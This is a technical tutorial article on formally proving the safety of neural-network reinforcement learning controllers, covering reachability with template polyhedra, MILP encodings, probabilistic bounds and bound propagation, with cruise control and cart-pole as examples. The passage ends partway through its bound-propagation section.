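# Proving that reinforcement learning controllers are safe when actions are continuous, time is continuous or several agents act

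## What is being proved, and about which system

A reinforcement learning controller is a neural network that has learned by trial and error to steer a physical system, such as a car or a robot arm. Proving it safe means showing mathematically that the system can never enter a state its designers have marked as unsafe, such as a collision. This is part of formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses proofs instead of trial runs to establish that programs and machines are correct. Researchers understand such proofs best for a single controller that picks from a short list of actions at fixed moments, but many real machines do not work that way.

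In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions without being told which are right. A number called the reward rates the results, and an algorithm adjusts the learner to accumulate more reward over time. An action may do its good or harm only much later, and *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) lists this delay among the method's distinguishing features. In *deep* reinforcement learning, the learner is a neural network, a chain of layers that each form weighted sums of their inputs and pass them through a simple function. This function is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is a fixed function, called the policy, from what the controller observes to what it does.

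### One car following another

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) explains safety with two cars on a straight road. The lead car drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The policy controls the car behind, which brakes or accelerates at 1 m/s² at every step. The *plant* is the system under control, here the two cars and their laws of motion. Its *state* is each car's position, speed and acceleration. The policy observes only the distance between the cars and the rear car's speed, perhaps with a small measurement error, and responds with an *action*. The *unsafe set* contains every state in which the rear car has reached or passed the lead car.

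Policy and plant running together, each feeding the other, form the *closed loop*. In symbols:

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}, a_t) + c_t, \qquad a_t = \sigma\big(g(x_{t-1}) + d_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\sigma$ is the policy. The function $f$ is the plant's rule of motion, and $g$ determines what the policy observes. The disturbances $c$ and $d$ affect the motion and the measurement respectively, and may take any value within given limits. A *trajectory* is a start state together with the actions and states that follow from it. The closed loop is safe if no trajectory, from any allowed start state and under any allowed disturbances, contains an unsafe state.

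A policy that always brakes meets this requirement, given enough room at the start, but it is useless as cruise control. The reward therefore has to favour good driving as well as avoiding crashes, and a policy that earns a decent reward can still crash often. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, trained five controllers on a similar two-car problem. The penalty for a collision was 2,000 points, while gentle driving earned at most 10 points per step. In 1,000 test runs each, the trained controllers still crashed 12 to 33 percent of the time.

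### Covering infinitely many states

Testing catches common failures like these but can miss rare ones. On another benchmark, Car2D, Kresse and colleagues ran a controller 1,000 times and saw no unsafe behaviour, yet their analysis of all possible runs found a potential violation after three time steps. To prove the controller safe, they had to change its action in 39 small regions of the state space, several of which the test runs had almost never visited. In those rarely visited regions, the original controller may have had real but rare failures, or the analysis may have been too cautious, and another thousand runs without a failure would not have settled which.

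Safety is hard to prove here because even the gap between two cars can take infinitely many values. Rounding does not help much, since it leaves the states between the rounded values unchecked and still takes a lot of computation. Bacci tried listing every state to three decimal places, but had to stop the comparison at six time steps because longer horizons took more than five hours to compute.

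Abstraction gets around this by working with sets. An *abstract state* is a set of concrete states that the analysis treats as one, such as a box or a polyhedron. For example, a box might contain all the states in which the gap is between 20 and 21 metres and the rear car is closing at 3 to 4 metres per second. If the policy brakes at 1 m/s² everywhere in this box, then in a simple model with steps of 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks by 0.3 to 0.4 metres during the next step and the closing speed drops by 0.1 metres per second. This one calculation covers the infinitely many states in the box, all of which move to a new box with a gap of 19.6 to 20.7 metres and a closing speed of 2.9 to 3.9 metres per second.

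The new box also contains states that the cars cannot reach. For example, they cannot have a gap of 20.7 metres at a closing speed of 3.9, because at that speed the gap would have shrunk by 0.4 metres, not 0.3. The *reachable set* holds the states that the closed loop can be in. The box is an *over-approximation* of this set, which means that it is a simpler set that contains every reachable state and may contain others. The analysis repeats the calculation from each new box and checks whether any box overlaps the unsafe set.

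The extra states make the result less precise, but the proof remains valid as long as the boxes include every state the cars can reach. A method is *sound* if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe system, which for a calculation with boxes means that the boxes must contain every possible trajectory. Soundness always refers to a model. If the real brakes are weaker than the equations assume, the car may crash even though the proof about the equations is correct.

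### Proved safe, shown unsafe, or neither

If no box overlaps the unsafe set, the closed loop is safe over the period analysed. An overlap does not prove that the loop is unsafe, because the overlapping part may contain only states that the loop cannot reach but the boxes include. Bacci and colleagues therefore let their procedure answer "inconclusive" in this case, and it may also never stop.

Showing that a system is unsafe requires a counterexample, meaning one concrete starting state from which the closed loop reaches an unsafe state. Searching for one is called *falsification*. Falsification is good at finding faults, but a search that finds none does not guarantee that the system is safe (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). Even a simulated crash may not be a real one, because numerical simulations have errors. The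 team behind CORA, a verification tool, therefore simulates random runs first and, if one breaks the requirement, confirms that run with a sound set-based calculation (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

One analysis can give different answers for different start states. The procedure in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides the start states into cells, marks a cell as falsified when it finds a confirmed unsafe trajectory starting there, and keeps working on the unresolved cells. A falsified cell may also contain safe start states, but the procedure excludes the whole cell so that the verified region contains only safe ones.

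Better methods reduce the number of inconclusive answers but cannot eliminate them. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result showing that, for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system reaches a given set.

### One decision or a whole run

A good deal of work on neural networks concerns *open-loop* verification, which checks whether any input from a given set leads to a forbidden output, and covers the network alone rather than the closed loop. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, where the property to prove is that no sensor reading within the noise limits makes the policy choose "forward". The proof needs no model of how the robot moves, and general-purpose network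 verifiers can carry it out.

An open-loop check covers only one decision, though, and a crash may have its cause many decisions earlier. In the two-car problem, with the lead car at constant speed, a car that closes at speed $v$ and can brake at rate $b$ needs a gap larger than $v^2/2b$. At a closing speed of 8 m/s and a braking rate of 1 m/s², that is 32 metres. If the gap is only 25 metres, full braking is the right decision at every instant and would pass an open-loop check each time, but the cars still collide because the following car reached that gap at too high a speed. Small errors can also add up over many decisions, and Marzari and colleagues stress that a policy that is robust at each single step may still become unsafe over a long run.

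A safety claim about a moving machine requires *closed-loop* verification, which follows the policy and plant together over time. This is harder than verifying the network alone, because the imprecision of each step carries over into the next. Researchers run separate competitions for the two problems, VNN-COMP for networks alone and a category of ARCH-COMP for networks in a closed loop.

Both kinds of verification prove something about a finished policy without changing it. A runtime shield checks each proposed action while the machine is running and overrides those that could lead to harm. Constrained training includes the safety requirement in the learning process.

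### Actions, time and agents

Any model of a closed loop involves three choices that decide which methods apply.

Actions may be finite or continuous. With a finite list, such as brake or accelerate, the network gives each action a score and the highest score wins. With continuous actions the network outputs the number itself. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of such a system as

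$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \big(F(x) + B\,u(x) + \epsilon\big)\,\delta$$

where $F$ describes how the plant moves by itself, $u(x)$ is the network's output, $B$ translates that output into an effect on the state, $\epsilon$ is a disturbance and $\delta$ is the length of the step. A box of states on which a two-action policy could do only two things now yields a whole range of outputs, and the output varies with the state inside the box.

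Time may be stepwise or continuous. In a stepwise model, the state is defined only at the ticks of a clock. In a continuous model, a differential equation governs the state at every instant, but the policy usually still reads the state at intervals and holds each action constant until the next reading. This is called *sample-and-hold* control. A stepwise analysis can miss a collision that happens between ticks. Suppose two cars are 10 centimetres apart and closing at 5 metres per second, and the brakes change their relative speed at 100 m/s², the unrealistically high limit in the two-car problem of Kresse and colleagues. After 0.05 seconds the gap is minus 2.5 centimetres, which means the cars have collided, but after 0.1 seconds it is 10 centimetres again. An analysis with a step of 0.1 seconds would include only the safe states at the start and end.

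Finally, the system may have one agent or several. In a single-agent model, everything other than the policy follows fixed rules or varies within fixed limits. A multi-agent model includes other decision-makers, which respond to what the policy does and may each observe something different.

Many ordinary controllers are difficult in all these respects. Motor torque is continuous, physical systems keep changing between samples, and traffic includes other drivers. Some controllers, though, have only a short list of actions. VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, issues one of nine advisories to the pilot each second. But the pilot then has some freedom in how to fly, and a proof has to allow for that.

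Versions of the same problem can differ on several of these points at once, as the cruise-control examples show:

| | Bacci and colleagues | Kresse and colleagues | Sasaki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | brake or accelerate | finitely many accelerations | any acceleration in a continuous range |
| Time | steps of 0.1 s | continuous, one decision every 0.1 s | continuous, one decision every 0.1 s |
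| Lead car | constant speed | constant speed | brakes suddenly, as scripted |
| Unsafe when | the gap is zero or less | the gap is zero or less | the gap is below 10 m plus 1.4 s of travel |
| Duration | unlimited | unlimited | 5 s |

In none of them does the lead car make decisions of its own.

In August 2021, Bacci and colleagues presented a method for proving safety without a time limit, for one policy with finitely many actions and fixed time steps. They said it could be extended to multi-agent systems, continuous time, continuous actions and automated abstraction refinement. This last extension concerns the method more than the system. It would let the computer split or reshape abstract states that are too coarse, whereas the 2021 method relied on a person to choose suitable shapes. In a doctoral thesis a month later, Bacci returned to continuous actions and predicted that the errors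 from enclosing each step's result in a simple shape would build up faster than before. Progress since then has been uneven. All 12 benchmarks in the 2026 competition come from continuous-time models, but Marzari and colleagues still list multi-agent systems among the open challenges.

### What to settle before starting a proof

Anyone who carries out or judges a proof should first establish what is executed. In one competition benchmark, the plant receives the network's output minus 10, so a proof about the raw output would be about a different system. They should also check when the policy acts. Immrax, one of the four tools in the 2026 competition, models the network as responding continuously and drops the sample-and-hold from every benchmark it analyses. It also matters who else acts, and whether the model gives them predetermined behaviour, a range of possible behaviour or a policy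 of their own. Finally, they should check how long the proof covers, because a proof for 5 seconds doesn't establish safety after that.

Whether a safety proof should give a yes-or-no answer or a probability depends on the disturbances. If they stay within fixed limits, a proof can cover all of them and conclude that a crash is impossible. If a disturbance follows a bell curve, its size has no upper limit, so a crash usually has some chance of happening, however small, and the useful result is a bound on that chance.

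## The basic procedure: one agent, fixed steps, a few actions

Bacci and colleagues' 2021 procedure starts from a set $X_0$ that contains every allowed start state. From $X_0$ it computes a set $X_1$ that contains every state the loop can reach in one step, then $X_2$ from $X_1$, and so on. Each set is a union of polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces, such as boxes. The hard parts are computing these polyhedra without leaving out a reachable state and choosing shapes that allow the sequence to end.

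### When the procedure may stop

After each step the procedure makes two checks. If the sets computed so far overlap the unsafe set, it stops with the answer "inconclusive". Otherwise it checks whether the newest set lies inside the earlier ones:

$$X_k \subseteq X_0 \cup X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_{k-1}$$

If it does, the loop is safe for unlimited time. Every state in the union on the right, $U$, belongs to some $X_i$, so the state one step later belongs to $X_{i+1}$. This set is either part of $U$ or equal to $X_k$, which lies inside $U$. The loop starts in $U$, and no step leads out of it. A set with this property is an *invariant*, and because $U$ contains no unsafe state, the loop never reaches one.

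The second check may never succeed, even for a safe system, because the sets may keep reaching new states. Larger sets make the check easier to pass because they are more likely to contain the sets that follow from them. But they are also more likely to overlap the unsafe set, so the shapes have to be loose in some directions and tight in others.

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) also proves safety for unlimited time in a model with fixed steps, but it works directly with invariants instead of computing which states the loop reaches.

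### Template polyhedra

A *template* is a finite list of directions, chosen before the analysis begins. For each direction $\delta$ in the list, the procedure finds how far a set $X$ extends that way:

$$\rho(\delta) = \max_{x \in X} \langle \delta, x \rangle$$

Here $\langle \delta, x \rangle$ is the sum of the state variables weighted by the entries of $\delta$. The *template polyhedron* of $X$ is the set of points whose weighted sum is at most $\rho(\delta)$ for every direction $\delta$ in the template. It is the smallest polyhedron containing $X$ whose faces all point in directions from the template.

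A box is the special case in which each direction involves a single variable, so the polyhedron sets an upper and a lower limit for each variable. An octagon also limits the sums and differences of pairs of variables. In the earlier example with two cars, the box after one step of braking had an impossible corner, with a gap of 20.7 metres and a closing speed of 3.9 metres per second. An octagon limits the sum of these two numbers to 24.5, the largest value it can really take. The sum at the corner is 24.6, so the octagon excludes that corner.

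More directions give a tighter fit, but the procedure has to solve an optimisation problem for each one. A full octagon over the two-car model's six variables has 72 directions.

### Why boxes and octagons failed for the two cars

Bacci and colleagues trained a cruise controller to keep a distance of 10 metres, let the cars start 20 to 40 metres apart, and tried three templates on it.

Boxes failed because they limit each car's position separately. Suppose the rear car is always 15 metres behind the lead car, which may be anywhere from 140 to 160 metres along the road. The rear car is then between 125 and 145 metres. The box with these limits also contains the state where the lead car is at 140 metres and the rear car is at 145, which is a crash. In the experiment, the boxes grew until they included a distance of zero, so the result was "inconclusive".

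Octagons limit the difference between the two positions, so the cars stayed apart in every octagon. But octagons also limit each position, and the lead car moves forward 2.8 metres at every step. Each new octagon lay further along the road than the earlier ones and never fitted inside them, so the procedure kept producing octagons without end.

The template that worked has eight directions, which give upper and lower limits for the rear car's acceleration, the lead car's speed, the difference between the speeds and the distance between the cars. It does not limit absolute position, so each polyhedron extends along the whole road, and a new polyhedron fits inside an old one if its ranges for these four quantities lie within the old one's. The template can omit absolute position here because neither the policy nor the cars' relative motion depends on it. The same template would be much less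 useful on a road with a traffic light, where position matters.

A person had to find this template, although it then worked for every cruise controller in the experiments. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) automate this task in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*. At each step, their algorithm derives new directions from the network's weights and the shape of its activation functions. They demonstrated it on plants with linear equations.

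### One optimisation for each direction

To compute the next set, the procedure goes through every combination of an action $a$, a case of the plant's equations, a polyhedron $X'$ from the current set and a template direction $\delta$. Cases arise when the equations change with the state, as they do when a ball hits the ground. For each combination it solves one problem:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \langle \delta, p \rangle \\
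\text{subject to}\quad & p = f'(x, a) + c, \quad y = g(x) + d, \quad \sigma(y) = a, \\
& x \in X', \quad c \in C, \quad d \in D
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x$ is the present state, $p$ is the state one step later and $y$ is what the policy observes. The function $f'$ is the plant's rule of motion in the current case, $C$ contains the allowed disturbances to the motion, and $D$ contains those to the measurement. The solver maximizes how far $p$ lies in direction $\delta$ over all allowed states and disturbances, so the maximum is a bound that holds for all of them. The bounds for all directions together define one new polyhedron.

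The condition $\sigma(y) = a$ limits the problem to states in which the policy takes action $a$. If the policy brakes in one part of a polyhedron and accelerates in the rest, the procedure produces two new polyhedra, one for each action. If the policy never accelerates in the polyhedron, the problem for "accelerate" has no solution and the procedure produces no polyhedron for that action. For the two cars, each polyhedron requires solving up to 16 problems (2 actions × 1 case × 8 directions). Every new polyhedron can split again at the next step, so the number of polyhedra can grow quickly.

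Each problem is a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. MILP solvers find the true maximum if they have enough time. To use them, Bacci and colleagues had to express both the network and the plant as linear constraints.

The network takes the action with the highest score. If $z_j$ is the score of action $j$, the network takes action $a$ when $z_j - z_a \le 0$ for every $j$. When several actions tie for the highest score, they all satisfy this condition and the procedure follows each of them, which is harmless.

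The rectified linear units need whole-number variables. Let $s$ be the weighted sum that enters a unit and $z = \max(s, 0)$ its output. The *big-M encoding* adds a variable $q$ that must be 0 or 1, and a large constant $M$:

$$0 \le z - s \le Mq, \qquad 0 \le z \le M(1-q)$$

With $q = 0$, these constraints force $z = s$ and allow only sums that are zero or positive. With $q = 1$, they force $z = 0$ and allow only sums that are zero or negative. Together the two cases describe the unit exactly, provided that $M$ is at least as large as the largest possible $|s|$. If $M$ is too small, the program leaves out real behaviour without warning, and the procedure may classify an unsafe loop as safe. Bacci writes that $M$ can come from the bounds on reachable values or from experiment. Only calculated bounds are good enough for a proof, so anyone judging a proof should check how $M$ was chosen.

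Each unit adds one such variable. The cruise controllers had two hidden layers of 64 units each, which makes 128 variables and $2^{128}$ combinations of units switched on and off. A solver can usually rule out most of these without trying them, but the time it needs may still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### Plants with curved equations

Linear equations of motion can go into the program as they are. The equations of cart-pole, a standard problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, are not linear. For these, Bacci and colleagues build a lookup table. They put a box around the possible values of the variables in the nonlinear terms, divide it into small cells, and calculate for each cell an interval that is guaranteed to contain the result.

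For example, if $y = x^2$ and $x$ is between 0 and 2, a table with two cells bounds $y$ between 0 and 1 when $x$ is between 0 and 1, and between 1 and 4 when $x$ is between 1 and 2. The program has one integer variable per cell and a constraint that makes exactly one cell active. It can then combine any $x$ in the active cell with any $y$ in the corresponding interval, including false pairs such as $x = 1.1$ and $y = 4$. Smaller cells allow fewer false pairs but add more variables. The table can only cover a box of limited size, so the template must give limits for every variable in a nonlinear term.

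*OVERT* (2021), which handles the same kind of closed loop, instead encloses each curve between straight-line segments and passes these to a mixed-integer solver. It computed tighter reachable sets in less time than simple adaptations of existing tools to nonlinear plants.

### Training the boundaries away

Much of this effort is necessary because the boundary between states where the network brakes and states where it accelerates can cut through a polyhedron anywhere. In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prevent this during training. They divide the state space into a grid of boxes and give the network the limits of the current box instead of the exact state, so it has to take the same action everywhere in a box.

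To find the possible next states from a box, the analysis evaluates the network once, moves the box according to the plant's equations and records which grid boxes the result touches. In one example, a car has a position between 0 and 0.2 and a velocity between 0 and 0.02, and the network pushes it to the right. The resulting box covers positions from 0.11 to 0.39 and velocities from 0.015 to 0.025, and it touches four grid boxes. The finished model has finitely many states, so standard model-checking software can verify safety and other requirements.

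The resulting controllers performed about as well as conventionally trained ones on four control problems. Finer grids gave better control but made verification require more computation. The method does not help verify a controller that already exists.

### What the 2021 experiments proved

Bacci and colleagues tested their procedure on three problems, with a limit of 300 seconds for each controller on a four-core computer. The times, steps and polyhedra in the table are averages over the successful proofs only.

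| Problem | Shape | Proved safe | Steps until invariant | Polyhedra | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
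| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

In the bouncing-ball problem, the controller can hit the ball downwards with a piston to keep it from coming to rest. The ball starts 7 to 10 metres up and rebounds from the ground at 90 percent of its speed. With only two variables, height and velocity, even boxes were precise enough.

The cruise controllers had already passed a test before verification. Those rewarded with one point for every step without a crash had to survive all 1,000 steps of a run on average, and the others had to reach a minimum score. Verification then showed that 20 of the 22 were safe for unlimited time from every start state in the given range.

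Allowing for errors of up to 0.05 m in the measured distance and 0.05 m/s in the measured speed reduced the number of controllers proved safe from 20 to 5. Bacci and colleagues interpret this as a loss of safety, but their procedure cannot show that a controller is unsafe. Some of the 17 controllers without a proof may have been safe, with the proof failing because the sets became too coarse or the time ran out. Sensor errors also make the analysis harder, because near the boundary between braking and accelerating the policy may take either action from the same state, and the procedure has to follow both.

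For cart-pole, a state was unsafe if the pole leaned more than 12 degrees. Boxes and octagons over all four variables did not prove safety. The custom template was an octagon over just the pole's angle and angular velocity, which are the variables in the nonlinear terms. Bacci and colleagues had removed the usual limits on the cart's position, so the proofs show that the pole stays up but not that the cart stays on its track. With steps of 0.001 seconds, the procedure found an invariant after an average of 27 steps, or 0.027 seconds of simulated motion.

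They also tried a simpler method on the same controllers. It uses only the network to calculate the range of observations for which each action is possible, then analyses the plant with these ranges in place of the network. It failed to prove any of the controllers safe, which suggests that the analysis has to track how the network's decision depends on the state within each set.

### When actions sometimes go wrong

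If faults occur at random, a crash may be possible but very unlikely. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) calculate upper bounds on the probability of a crash. Their policies always choose the same action in the same state, but a faulty mechanism carries out the action twice with probability 0.2.

The analysis first divides each box into parts where the policy takes a single action. To do this, it computes bounds on an extra network output that is negative exactly where the policy takes action $a$. If the upper bound for a part is below zero, the policy takes $a$ everywhere in that part, and if the lower bound is above zero, it takes $a$ nowhere. If neither holds, the analysis cuts the part in half and checks each half.

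The result is a *Markov decision process*, a finite model in which each step is a free choice followed by a random draw. The choice is which part of the box contains the true state, and the draw is whether the fault occurs. The worst sequence of choices gives an upper bound on the probability of failure from any state in the starting box. If the bound is too high to be useful, the analysis splits the starting box and recalculates.

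This worked for seven time steps on two problems, a pendulum and cart-pole. The pendulum model grew to about 225,000 abstract states and took around 50 minutes, while the cart-pole model had up to about 75,000 states and took around 30 minutes. The bound was zero for some of the pendulum's start states, which proves that no combination of faults could cause a failure from those states within the seven steps.

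### When the policy itself is random

Many reinforcement learning policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that the network calculates. Randomness lets a policy explore during training and makes it harder for an opponent to predict. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) verify such policies when they choose from a finite list of actions. This is harder than handling faults, because a fault has the same probability in every state, while the policy's probabilities change from state to state, even within one polyhedron.

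The network converts its scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{z_i - z_j}}$$

The second form shows that the probability of action $j$ rises with its own score and falls when any other score rises. Two MILPs for each action give the lowest and highest score, $L_i$ and $U_i$, that it can receive anywhere in the polyhedron. The probability of $j$ is therefore at most the value for its own highest score and the lowest scores of all the others, and at least the value for the opposite combination:

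$$\frac{e^{L_j}}{e^{L_j} + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{U_i}} \;\le\; p_j \;\le\; \frac{e^{U_j}}{e^{U_j} + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{L_i}}$$

For example, if the score for braking lies between 1 and 2 and the score for accelerating between 0 and 1, the policy brakes with a probability between 0.50 and 0.88. The true range may be narrower, because the extreme scores may occur in different states. With two actions, a solver can find the exact range by maximising and minimising the difference between the scores.

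The 2022 paper gives a different, incorrect formula for the upper bound, which uses one minus the lowest score for each of the other actions. If two actions both have a score of 0, each has a probability of 0.5, but that formula gives an upper bound of 0.27. Anyone who implements the method should use the bounds derived above, and the published results are guarantees only if the paper's software used them too.

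### From intervals to a guarantee

The finite model is now an *interval Markov decision process* (IMDP), in which each probability is known only to lie within an interval. Each polyhedron is one abstract state, divided into parts. For every part and every action, the model contains a transition to the polyhedron that the action leads to, labelled with the interval for that action's probability. If two actions lead to the same polyhedron, their intervals are added together. An abstract state counts as a failure if it contains an unsafe state.

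The worst case assumes that an imaginary opponent chooses the part, then chooses any probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to 1. Suppose that braking leads to a polyhedron with a failure bound of 0.1 and accelerating leads to one with a bound of 0.6. In the example above, the lowest possible probability of braking is 0.5, so the opponent chooses that, and the bound becomes $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.35$. If the policy actually brakes with a probability of 0.8 in the state in question, the same calculation gives only 0.20.

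Bacci and Parker prove that the worst case in the IMDP is never lower than the true probability of failure. Write $P_k(s)$ for the true probability of failing within $k$ steps from state $s$, and $V_k(\hat{s})$ for the worst case from an abstract state $\hat{s}$ that contains $s$. For $k = 0$ the claim holds, because $\hat{s}$ counts as a failure whenever $s$ is unsafe. For larger $k$, if $\hat{s}$ counts as a failure then $V_k(\hat{s}) = 1$ and nothing remains to prove. Otherwise, let the opponent choose the part that contains $s$, and the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ that the policy really uses there. These lie within the intervals, so the opponent may choose them. If the claim holds for $k-1$ steps, then

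$$P_k(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P_{k-1}(s_a) \;\le\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, V_{k-1}(\hat{s}_a) \;\le\; V_k(\hat{s})$$

where action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s_a$ and from the chosen part to the polyhedron $\hat{s}_a$, which contains $s_a$. The last step holds because the opponent's best choice is at least as bad as this particular one. The proof in the paper instead sets every probability to its upper limit, and these limits can add up to more than 1. The theorem survives this slip, since the true probabilities do the same job.

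Wide intervals make the bound useless, so the procedure keeps splitting a polyhedron until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen threshold within any part. It first evaluates the policy at 1,000 random points. If the probabilities at these points vary too much, it splits the polyhedron without solving any MILP. Otherwise, it uses MILPs to check the whole polyhedron. It always cuts along a template direction, at the place that best separates states with high and low probabilities.

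### What the probabilistic bounds were worth

For cruise control, Bacci and Parker calculated bounds for seven steps with different shapes and thresholds. To save time, they could merge a new polyhedron into an earlier one that contained it. Each entry gives the time taken and the upper bound on the probability of a crash.

| Shape | Threshold | With merging | Without merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.5 | 0.62 in 29 min | 0.17 in 64 min |
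| Octagons | 0.5 | 0.12 in 30 min | 0.12 in 52 min |
| Custom | 0.5 | 0.53 in 34 min | 0.16 in 48 min |
| Boxes | 0.33 | 0.084 in 85 min | 0.040 in 176 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | 0.078 in 60 min | 0.031 in 152 min |
| Custom | 0.33 | 0.47 in 70 min | 0.038 in 113 min |

The bounds range from 0.031 to 0.62 for the same problem, and Bacci and Parker attribute the difference to the abstraction. Merging was especially harmful with the custom template, which they had fitted to the policy's decision boundary. They think this was because the template produced very large polyhedra, which absorbed many smaller ones. When a large polyhedron touched the unsafe set, all the polyhedra merged into it took on its high probability of failure.

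The seven steps also cover only 0.7 seconds of driving. In the worst permitted start state, the cars are 3 metres apart and closing at 4 metres per second. Even if the rear car accelerates the whole time, it gains only about 3.05 metres, so it can crash only if it starts almost exactly in that state and keeps accelerating. A bound of 0.62 is therefore far too pessimistic, and even a bound of zero would be little evidence that the controller is safe to drive with.

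The analysis could cover 20 steps of the bouncing ball. With octagons, it took 33 minutes and gave a bound of zero, even for the larger of two sets of start states. With boxes and merging, the bound for the same start states was 0.63. A pendulum with three actions was harder, taking about 70 minutes to reach a bound of 0.057 for six steps. Seven steps exceeded the three-hour limit.

The stopping test that gave guarantees over unlimited time in 2021 rarely helps here. Softmax gives every action a probability above zero, so an invariant would have to contain the results of every action, however unlikely, from each of its states. Few plants stay safe when any action can occur in any state, so Bacci considered an invariant highly unlikely and used the containment check only for merging.

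### Where the restrictions come in

**The list of actions** lets the procedure solve a separate set of problems for each action $a$, using the condition $\sigma(y) = a$. The action is constant within each problem, which keeps the two-car equations linear. If the policy outputs a number instead, that number becomes another variable. A MILP can still handle it if the plant responds to it linearly, but not if the equations multiply it by something that depends on the state. There is also no longer a separate polyhedron for each action, so one polyhedron has to enclose the results of a whole range of outputs, and the extra states it includes carry over into the next step. In the probabilistic version, the list also limits each part of an abstract state to one successor per action, while a policy that draws a number from a continuous range has infinitely many possible successors.

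The procedure uses **fixed steps** because the equation $p = f'(x, a) + c$ relates the state at one time step to the state at the next. It checks only the states at these time steps against the unsafe set. If the plant follows a differential equation, someone must first convert it to this form. The cart-pole model does this with a simple approximation, and the proof then holds for the approximation.

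The procedure assumes **a single agent** because the program contains only one network. The program can also include a second network with known weights, but that network adds its own whole-number variables, and the procedure must then consider every combination of the agents' actions. Three aircraft with nine possible advisories each have 729 combinations at every step. A human driver has no network to encode, so the program can include the driver only as a disturbance. The proof must then cover any behaviour within the given limits, including behaviour that no real driver would show.

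## Continuous actions: bounding what the controller can output

A policy that outputs a number, such as a motor torque, may give a different output at every state in a set, so the analysis can no longer handle one constant action at a time. Bacci predicted that errors would build up faster for such policies. This is a form of the *wrapping effect*, in which error grows because the analysis encloses each step's result in a simple shape and starts the next step from that shape. The analysis can also fail to preserve which action belongs to which state, and this error needs a different remedy.

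### Two ways to lose precision

The wrapping effect occurs even when the closed-loop dynamics are known exactly. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin, and the start set is an upright square centred there that extends 1 unit along each axis. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it extends $\sqrt{2}$ units. The next step rotates this larger box, so the box around the result is wider by another factor of $\sqrt{2}$. After eight steps the box is $(\sqrt{2})^8 = 16$ times as wide as the start square, although the true set has made one full turn and is back where it began.

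Ignoring how the policy's output depends on the state can make the calculated range too wide even when there is only one state variable. Let the state $x$ lie between −1 and 1, let the next state be $x + u$, and let the policy output $u = -0.5x$, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges gives a next state between −1.5 and 1.5. This range is too wide because it includes the case where $x = 1$ and the output is 0.5, but the policy outputs −0.5 at $x = 1$. The next state is actually $0.5x$, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. After ten steps, the calculated range is 58 times as wide as at the start, while the true range has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original width.

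Early tools for continuous actions calculated a range for the network's output and passed it to separate software that handled the plant. Manganaris and colleagues report that errors compounded rapidly in these combinations and attribute this to the wrapping effect. Passing only a range also discards information about how the action depends on the state.

### Bounds that depend on the state

The remedy for lost dependence is to bound the action by functions of the state instead of by fixed numbers:

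$$\underline{a}^{\top} x + \underline{b} \;\le\; u(x) \;\le\; \overline{a}^{\top} x + \overline{b} \qquad \text{for every } x \text{ in the box}$$

In the example, suppose the analysis shows that $u$ is always within $e$ of $-0.5x$. The next state is then within $e$ of $0.5x$. A range of radius $r$ therefore becomes one of radius $0.5r + e$, compared with $1.5r$ when the separate ranges were added. With $e = 0.05$, the radius falls from 1 to 0.55, then to 0.325, and settles towards 0.1.

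*Bound propagation* computes bounds of this kind by working through the network's layers. The best-known family of methods is CROWN. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes an implementation, which for a network of rectified linear units works as follows:

1. A forward pass with intervals finds the lowest and highest input, $l$ and $h$, that each unit can receive. If $l \ge 0$, the unit passes its input on unchanged, and if $h \le 0$, it outputs zero. If the range includes both signs, the unit is *unstable*.
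2. Two straight lines enclose each unstable unit: $\alpha s \le \max(s, 0) \le h(s - l)/(h - l)$. The slope $\alpha$ may be any number from 0 to 1.
3. A backward pass starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's units. For an upper bound, it replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its upper line and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line. This gives a weighted sum of the layer before, and the pass continues until only the network's inputs remain.
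4. To turn the result into a number, the method sets each input to whichever end of its range gives the worst value.

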